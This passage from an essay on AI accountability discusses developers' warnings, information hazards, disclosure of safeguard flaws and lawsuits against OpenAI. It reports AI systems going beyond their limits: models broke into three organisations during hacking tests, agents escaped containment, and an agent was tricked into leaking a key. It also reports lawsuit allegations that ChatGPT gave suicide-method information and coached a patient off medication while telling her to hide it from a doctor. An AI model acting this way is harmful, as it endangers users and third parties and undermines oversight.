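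Some executives were more candid in private. In a 1963 memo, Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, described the company's business as selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as evidence that senior executives already knew smoking was dangerous. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* records that a 1969 proposal from the same company includes the sentence "Doubt is our product". After leaks and lawsuits made such papers public, critics could not only argue about the science but also show that the companies had misled people. This also made it harder to blame smokers for their own illnesses.

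The tobacco companies often chose their words carefully. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, wrote that its strategy had been to create doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it", according to SourceWatch. Private views also didn't always contradict public ones. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's files, describes company scientists in 1995 privately doubting that nicotine alone explained why people smoked. The most damaging documents showed an executive plainly accepting something the company disputed in public.

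When tobacco companies began to admit some of the harm their products caused, campaigners changed their approach. *Trust Us*, by the British group Action on Smoking and Health, compared these admissions with the companies' conduct. The companies were spending more on marketing and still opposed rules like those for other consumer products. This later work is a closer precedent for AI than the exposure of the companies' memos.

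### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways to slow AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

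akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub who saved a copy of the list that day, counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind.

OpenAI agreed that the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic welcomed the agreement across the field. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

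Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore quite unlike one from 2024, in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, as The Hill reported. The 2026 signatories took a position that at least two of their employers shared. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that agreement among such bitter rivals still deserved attention. The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but it contained no new test results for outsiders to check.

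### Amodei's essay and the replies

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the faults seen in the Hugging Face attack could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Besides the embedded evaluators, he proposed coordination among companies in democratic countries and agreements with authoritarian governments.

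Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed support for the plan. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed all of it. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

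Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but described a slower pace. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

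### Four readings of the warnings

Developers might warn about their own products because they believe the warnings, because danger makes a product sound powerful, because they want rules that keep rivals out, or because they are preparing for lawsuits. Each motive would lead a company to behave somewhat differently.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The company gives up revenue or its lead, even when nobody would notice | Its leaders privately call the danger small |
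| Advertising | Warnings cluster around launches and share sales, and stress power over specific faults | The company publishes failures that make its product look unreliable |
| Rules that favour incumbents | It seeks permits or fixed costs that newcomers can't afford | It seeks rules that cost it more than smaller rivals |
| Preparation for liability | It asks for legal immunity in exchange for disclosing risks | It asks lawmakers to keep it fully liable |

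Some of Anthropic's decisions do seem to have hurt it commercially. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei saying that holding back the Mythos model from February to June 2026 probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months. He also worked on AI risks in 2016, years before he had a company to promote, which is evidence that he was sincere then, though his financial interests have since changed enormously.

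The case that these warnings are advertising rests mainly on timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic published the September essay while it was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of that essay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. The fall in shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, reported by Mynavi News, is more informative. It came after Amodei mentioned that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software. Some investors apparently treated an essay about safety as news of what the product could do. That doesn't show that Amodei intended it, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often reveal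 things that embarrass the companies.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes the incumbency argument in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), saying that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out everyone else. However, Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies, as Lawfare noted, and in June Anthropic asked Congress for fines based on global revenue, according to Quartz (2026). A compulsory wait would also do the most harm to a company whose models already do much of its research. But Amodei has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's answers. Such a crackdown would make it harder for others to catch up, so his policy requests are mixed evidence for the incumbency argument.

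OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly on liability. In April they backed opposing Illinois bills on who should pay for an AI catastrophe (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). OpenAI's preferred bill would have protected developers that published safety reports from liability, unless they caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. Amodei argues in his second essay that obeying AI laws should not shield a company that fails to take reasonable care. The motive of preparing for lawsuits therefore fits OpenAI's conduct in Illinois better than Anthropic's.

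More than one reading can be true of the same company. An engineer who signs a letter anonymously has little to gain from the publicity, even if the marketing department welcomes it. A sincere warning can also come with a self-serving remedy. Karpf's main objection to Amodei's proposal, that the industry should not police itself, holds even if Amodei is sincere.

### Comparing promises with conduct

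#### The pledge to pause

In the 2023 first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

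Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead. The July signatories thought that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone, so the argument is not just an excuse. But the exception for when Anthropic lacks a significant lead could apply most of the time. In November, Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Freedom Bunker reported. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

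Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find out. If Anthropic instead promised to stop at a stated test result, outsiders could check whether it kept the promise.

Anthropic has in some ways acted more cautiously since it dropped the pledge. It held back Mythos and later delayed a training run. Outsiders can't easily verify the delay because they never saw the original schedule, but Tech Trenches found a second source, the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, the company told investors that it had postponed training a new model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the prospectus is better evidence than an essay. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to check the dates and whether the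 company observes the 14-day wait.

Even a promise the company keeps can be too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for argument's sake that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous abilities. Under that assumption, which he calls optimistic, researchers would still get only 12 extra weeks in total.

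Watchdogs also need to check which document contains a promise. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes under that law. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for this purpose, and Mowshowitz complains that the company now has one document for the law and another "for real". Breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might embarrass Anthropic without violating its duty to follow the legal framework. If Anthropic materially changes the legal framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

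#### Lobbying and political spending

Companies can warn about AI in general while opposing particular rules. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for an AI licensing agency. The next year, the company opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but critics who quote only his 2023 testimony give a misleading picture of what he supports.

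Federal lobbying reports show outsiders how much companies spend on lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Meta spent more than $24 million. The reports list the bills a company lobbied on but generally not which side it took, so a watchdog has to combine them with letters, testimony and accounts from legislators to work out the company's position.

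Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state-by-state AI regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That group doesn't have to name its donors, and the gift is public because Anthropic announced it.

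Anthropic's donation matches its public statements, although a company seeking rules that favoured it might donate too. Brockman's donation is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's support for slowing AI if necessary. OpenAI can reply that he was spending his own money and that federal rules would work better than differing state laws. A watchdog could test the second claim by checking whether OpenAI supports a specific federal bill with binding limits.

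#### Scorecards

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers relied on public evidence, so a company that kept good security measures secret would also score badly. The low scores show that outsiders couldn't confirm that the companies kept this promise, but they don't show that the companies broke it.

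The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, has outside experts grade companies on a wider range of practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people, although several were openly trying to build it. These grades depend on what the graders value, and a reader who thinks loss of control is unlikely will give that D less weight. A list of dated promises, each with evidence that the company kept or broke it, would be harder to dispute.

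### What a company's own warning does for a critic

Developers warn about the technology in general but tend to be reassuring about the models they sell. Anthropic has warned of catastrophe while judging the risk from its own models to be very low, and METR found that one such judgement lacked adequate support. Critics are still needed to check these claims about particular models. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

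A leaked memo calling AI dangerous would cause little scandal if the chief executive had already published an essay on AI's dangers. A document would be more damaging if it showed that the company knew of a particular fault and left it out of a system card, or that it privately estimated a much higher risk than it had told the public.

The warnings do make critics easier to take seriously. In 1972 the reactor critics needed Oak Ridge scientists to testify under oath that they shared the critics' doubts, whereas a critic of AI can quote developers' own chief scientists. Legislators can use the warnings too. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws called for frontier developers to slow down together, in much the same language as the employees' letter. But relying on developers' warnings has drawbacks. Someone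 who cites Amodei on the danger will have to explain why he is wrong to reject a pause, and a company can become less worried when its interests change.

In a lawsuit, the warnings could help prove that harm was foreseeable. A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that a reasonable company would have foreseen that kind of harm. US courts usually let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. The warnings could matter most when a criminal misuses a model. In a statement to a Senate forum, the lawyer Mackenzie Arnold explained that courts may treat such misuse as breaking the link between the developer and the victim, but are less likely to if the developer could foresee the crime.

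A general essay about bioterrorism would not prove that the company had been careless with a particular model. An internal test showing that the model helped with the kind of attack that later happened would be much stronger evidence. Warnings can also help the defence. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) reports Stanford historian Robert Proctor's observation that tobacco companies eventually argued in court that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame. An AI developer might try the same argument against a customer who had read its warnings. The argument would be harder to use against the victim of an AI-assisted attack, who may never have used the product.

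## Findings too dangerous to publish in full

A developer's test results may be the best evidence that a model is dangerous, but some would also help people use the model to do harm. Critics have the same problem with their own discoveries. People are more likely to believe a warning that others can check, but the details needed to check it may be the ones an attacker needs.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined these hazards as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea that a skilled person could develop further. Drawing attention to public facts can also be hazardous, because it shows people which of many possible weapons are worth pursuing. A critic's warning can do this without any technical detail. Ayman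 al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make.

Bostrom's information hazards also include a company losing trade secrets to a rival and the damage done by embarrassing facts. But keeping a trade secret protects the company, while withholding instructions for a weapon protects other people. A single account of how testers got past a safety filter might help criminals, show a competitor how the filter works, and make the developer look careless. If the developer removes it and cites public safety, readers can't tell whether that was the main reason.

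### The hydrogen-bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, asked the US Department of Energy to check the technical content of a draft article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates. The editors wanted to show that official secrecy didn't work. The department replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

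Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the technical passages on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. He found "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He contrasted the case with the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971. There, he wrote, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment.

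Warren also proposed that the two sides try to settle through a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearance, who would review the disputed passages and report back in ten days. The offer failed, and the injunction took effect.

The government lost control of the information anyway. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The scientists also complained that the government's own court papers had in effect confirmed Morland's design. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from a computer programmer who had pieced together a design as a hobby. The Justice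 Department dropped the case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

No appeals court decided whether Warren was right. His ruling relied mainly on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons data no matter who produces it. The Act could also cover a model's answers about nuclear weapons, but the United States has no general law of this kind for AI, so critics who owe a developer no confidentiality can usually publish what they find.

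### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu ended in a more orderly way. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, feared that someone could misuse the methods. In December it recommended leaving them out of the published papers, according to MDedge, a medical news site. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that under this plan only selected scientists would get the full details.

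The board changed its mind on 30 March 2012, when NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supported full publication of both revised papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) said that both researchers had clarified their manuscripts and that the board had seen unpublished data on the disease as well as security information. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Kawaoka thought the board also better understood how the work could help public health. The World Health Organization had advised full publication in February, partly because nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the methods with selected scientists. The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Fouchier also needed a Dutch export licence, and both papers were out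 by the end of June.

The two sides could settle because people outside both laboratories read everything and the authors could revise their papers in response. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* describes how the board also published its vote and the dissenters' reasoning, so outsiders could see how divided the experts were before the methods were available to them.

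The dispute over the H5N1 studies arose after the scientists had done the work. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the day before the board announced its vote, the government adopted a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. AI evaluators could similarly agree with a developer on what they will publish before either side knows the results. That would make it harder for the developer to call results hazardous just because they are unwelcome.

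### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Software researchers routinely settle this conflict. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and agrees to wait before publishing. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days, then publishes even if the maker has done nothing. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.

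METR received such a report in 2026, when an independent researcher found a bug in its public website for viewing test transcripts that exposed unpublished data. METR took the faulty service offline, paid the researcher a reward and later described the episode in a public post (METR, 2026).

The arrangement works because the maker can remove the danger and can't stop the researcher from publishing after the deadline. But an AI developer can stop an evaluator from publishing if their contract gives the developer a veto, and developers can remove the danger posed by only some of the problems people find in models.

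### What a critic of AI can safely publish

The dangerous parts of a biological test are usually the questions and the model's correct answers. The number of participants, the comparison group, the success rates and the margins of error rarely help an attacker. The randomised biology trial with novices could report all of these. In a hacking test, evaluators can report how many practice systems a model broke into and withhold a working attack on real software. Readers can then judge the test's design, but they can't check whether the evaluators marked the answers correctly.

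A researcher who gets past a safeguard can say which protection failed, how often it failed and how much effort it took to get past it, without publishing the wording that worked.

Incident reports mostly describe events, which makes them safer to publish. The main hazard is that they could reveal an unrepaired hole in a victim's system, which another attacker could use. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests. On 27 July it notified them and Irregular, which had helped run the tests. Anthropic said the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and it published its account while still trying to reach the third. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its test environments had unintentionally allowed internet access. Other companies that run such tests need to know this, and it gives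 an attacker almost no help.

### Flaws that a developer can't patch

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, a hole in a safeguard is much like a software bug. The company can change the safeguard for every user at once, so it makes sense for a researcher to wait before publishing. But the same attack may work on other companies' models. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that researchers sometimes tell only one developer about a flaw that affects many.

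A developer can't patch a general ability in the same way. A model that explains virology well to a medical student may use much of the same knowledge to help someone make a weapon. Training the model to forget that knowledge could make it less useful to the student, and might not work completely. The developer can add filters or restrict who uses the model, but there is no date when a repair ends the danger.

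Open-weight models are a harder case because people keep their old copies when the developer releases a safer version. Anyone who has the weights may also discover the dangerous ability without reading the critic's report. Secrecy therefore protects people for less time, and the public has a greater need to know that the danger exists.

A delay can still be useful if other people prepare for the danger in the meantime. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their checks on customers, for example, and software makers could repair flaws that a new model is good at finding. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describes how Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. For such findings, the critic should base the delay on how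 long those preparations take.

### What the public learns under each remedy

| Remedy | What the public learns | Who can check the finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of a model | How it performs with a limited group first | People with early access | The developer chooses the group |
| Conclusions without methods | The result and how certain it is | Only the original team | Readers have to trust the team |
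| Trusted intermediaries | Their verdict and, ideally, their disagreements | The intermediaries | Whoever selects them can influence the verdict |
| Government recipients | Whatever officials release, possibly nothing | Officials | Officials may have their own reasons for secrecy |
| Delayed publication | Everything, after a set date | Anyone, eventually | Developers may have replaced the model by then |
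| Shared flaw-disclosure system | Details of a flaw once developers have responded | Affected developers, then other researchers | Some dangers have no repair |

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model it feared people would use for disinformation. It published successively larger versions over nine months so researchers could study the effects. RUSI treats the restricted release of Mythos as a continuation of this practice, but reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have. If they don't know which safeguards are switched on, they can't say what their results imply for the public version.

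Governments, unlike outside critics, can act on secret findings, but they may tell the public very little. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, for example, gave no details of the safeguard flaw behind it. According to RUSI, the White House and Anthropic have since been working on a framework for assessing how severe such flaws are. A published severity scale would let officials or critics tell the public how serious a flaw is without describing it.

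The most detailed proposal for reporting AI flaws is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors. They argue that many flaws now go unreported because researchers lack legal protection and have no good way to distribute what they find. The proposal would give good-faith researchers a safe harbour, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a central system that passes each report to every company it affects. It would help most with safeguard flaws that several models share, and less with reports of a dangerous general ability. The central system would also be a target for thieves, because it would hold a collection of unrepaired flaws.

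For most findings, it would be sensible to publish the conclusion and the main numbers immediately, let several independent reviewers see the rest, and set a date for reconsidering what to withhold. If the reviewers disagree, they should say so, as the biosecurity board did.

### Evaluators as targets

METR has published details of the two attacks it suffered in 2026. In March, one of its researchers put an AI-written web application on a personal server, and a flaw in the application silently switched off its login check. An attacker got an AI agent on the server to reveal a key to public models, then used about $600,000 of a developer's free credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its normal tests also use models heavily, and it had no way to limit spending on the key.

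In May, attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, the transcript website had the bug that the independent researcher later reported. METR had accidentally put some sensitive data from restricted models in the website's database. It found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug, but it turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. It later hired a security lead and planned to add a full-time security engineer.

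Protecting secrets also limits what evaluators can say. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the staff evaluating a model see its answers. It tells employees not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. Outside official statements, they should avoid even saying that no company is close to a certain ability, since this could reveal something about an unreleased model. The rule is reasonable, but it often prevents METR's best-informed people from correcting misleading public claims themselves.

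Security concerns also affect how much access evaluators get. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and identifies seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen passwords and access that continues after an evaluation ends. Google supported the project and has an interest in the subject, but the paper recommends making access safer, with measures such as narrower permissions and time limits, rather than reducing it. Keeping everything in-house does not guarantee safety either, since OpenAI failed to contain its own agents before the Hugging Face attack.

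### Telling a hazard from an excuse

Under California's and New York's AI laws, the developer decides first what to redact for public safety. The nuclear precedents give outsiders reason to be suspicious of such decisions. The AEC tried to keep the failed cooling tests quiet, and the Department of Energy classified a letter that merely pointed to published sources. When *The Progressive* later asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, the government classified his answer and didn't let the magazine's side read it.

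Critics can start by asking what an attacker could do with the missing passage. Publishing instructions for defeating a safeguard is obviously dangerous, but publishing the date managers learned of a problem, or the fact that they skipped a test, almost never is. Critics can also compare reports on different models. If a developer published its biological test scores when they were reassuring and withheld them once they rose, it should explain what changed. A more capable model can make the test questions and answers more dangerous to publish, but seldom the score itself.

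Someone who has read the full version can also tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR said in its report on the Hugging Face attack that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An evaluator could go further and say whether each removed item was dangerous to the public, a trade secret or neither.

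Warren's failed proposal suggests that a mixed panel should settle the disputes that remain. His panel would have included people from the media as well as weapons scientists, so some members would have known what readers need in order to judge a claim. Developers and evaluators now usually negotiate redactions between themselves, with nobody representing those readers.

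## Lawsuits backed by scientific evidence

Developers lose some control over what stays secret when someone sues them, because a judge can order them to hand over documents and can decide which ones the public may read. Outsiders have used lawsuits to make agencies enforce the law and to make companies pay for harm. A suit against an agency requires a law that sets out what the agency must do, and a suit for damages requires an injured person. But a suit can uncover useful documents even if the plaintiff loses.

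### DDT and the duty to act

Scientists on Long Island founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) in 1967, after suing to stop a county from spraying its marshes with the pesticide DDT. Under the federal pesticide law, a company had to register a pesticide with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. If there was a substantial question about its safety, the department had to start cancelling the registration, and the company then had to prove at a hearing that the pesticide was safe.

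In October 1969 EDF and other groups asked the department to cancel every use of DDT. The department began cancelling four uses and put off a decision on the rest. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in May 1970 that the delay amounted to a refusal, which EDF could challenge. In January 1971 the court ordered the government to start cancelling the remaining uses, because the department had conceded that DDT's safety was in question.

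EDF's scientists had good evidence for the hearing. Government researchers in Maryland had fed mallards DDE, the substance DDT turns into, and the ducks laid eggs with thinner shells that cracked more often. This helped explain why eagles and falcons were disappearing. The hearing lasted seven months and included 125 witnesses. The examiner recommended keeping the main uses of DDT, but William Ruckelshaus, the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency, overruled him in June 1972 and banned nearly all of them.

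So the judges only had to decide that the law required the agency to begin a process in which the manufacturers carried the burden of proof, without deciding whether DDT was too dangerous to sell. No American law creates such a process for frontier models, and outsiders can't make an attorney general enforce SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Tobacco and the documents

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954 and lost nearly every case for four decades. The companies outspent them and argued that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court threw out the award, and the family dropped the case in 1992.

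In 1994 states began to sue tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies could argue that an individual smoker had chosen to smoke, but they couldn't say that of a state. A state also didn't have to prove why a particular person got cancer, because epidemiologists could estimate how much of its total medical spending was due to smoking.

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota put unusual effort into discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. They obtained more than 30 million pages from the tobacco companies, along with the indexes the companies' lawyers had made to search them. The judge also ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 documents that their lawyers had withheld as confidential legal advice.

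The case settled in May 1998, shortly before the jury was due to deliberate. The companies agreed to pay the state $6.1 billion and to keep the documents open to the public. Public access mattered most to outsiders, because discovery documents normally stay confidential unless someone files them in open court. The University of California, San Francisco, now has more than 14 million tobacco documents online, and researchers still use them.

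### The claims in the Raine case

The best-known damages case against a frontier developer concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that the chatbot encouraged his dependence on it, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his family. They still have to prove these allegations.

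To win a product liability case, a plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty, that the product was defective or lacked a proper warning, that the defect or inadequate warning caused the injury, and that the injury did real damage. A negligence claim also requires proof that the company was careless. A strict-liability claim doesn't, but it applies only to products.

In suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence and consumer protection law. OpenAI also argued in one of the suits that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). British Columbia disagrees about that duty and has sued OpenAI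 for failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (tv3.lt, *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*).

In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines rely on both tests. For the second, they argue that a safer design was possible because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, so it could also have ended conversations about self-harm. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but nothing stopped the conversations or alerted his parents.

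The complaint also uses OpenAI's own system card as evidence against the company. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, with single questions, it scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI later released GPT-5 and published results for longer conversations, in which GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent. The Raines argue that the original tests missed the danger because people talk to ChatGPT at length. They could make this argument only because OpenAI published the second score, though that score doesn't show how the model behaved with Adam.

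The failure-to-warn claim concerns what OpenAI knew or could have known at the time. The Raines say a proper warning would have led them to monitor or prevent their son's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that parents often ignore warnings.

Causation is the hardest element to prove. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product.

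A jury could read the 100 messages as evidence that the safeguards worked at least some of the time, or that the system kept detecting an emergency but continued the conversation. Adam's earlier difficulties don't by themselves rule out liability, because California law requires only that the defect was a substantial factor in the death, and a company can be liable for harming someone who was already vulnerable. Misuse is a weak defence if the company should have expected it, and a distressed teenager's attempts to get around a safeguard seem easy to foresee.

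### The Wan complaint

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who had had epilepsy since she was 14, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, accusing ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They say that GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her off her seizure medication in about 25 days, and that the model told her not to mention it to a doctor.

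The parents' main argument relies on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a hard limit and should have used one for prescriptions.

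The comparison shows that OpenAI could rank a rule above users' wishes, but the two rules may not be equally easy to apply, because software can compare an answer with a known book, whereas medical advice depends on the patient. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, so a ban on the whole subject would deny many of them useful answers. The parents have a better case for a narrow rule against ChatGPT writing schedules for stopping prescription drugs.

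The physical evidence of causation may be stronger than in Raine. The complaint says the level of medication in Wan's body was one-fifth of the minimum effective level, and the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. But patients who take their medication also die of epilepsy, and a jury would have to decide whether Wan would have stopped taking hers without ChatGPT's plan. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had since discontinued the model. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, the day after she reportedly died.

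### Where the private cases stand

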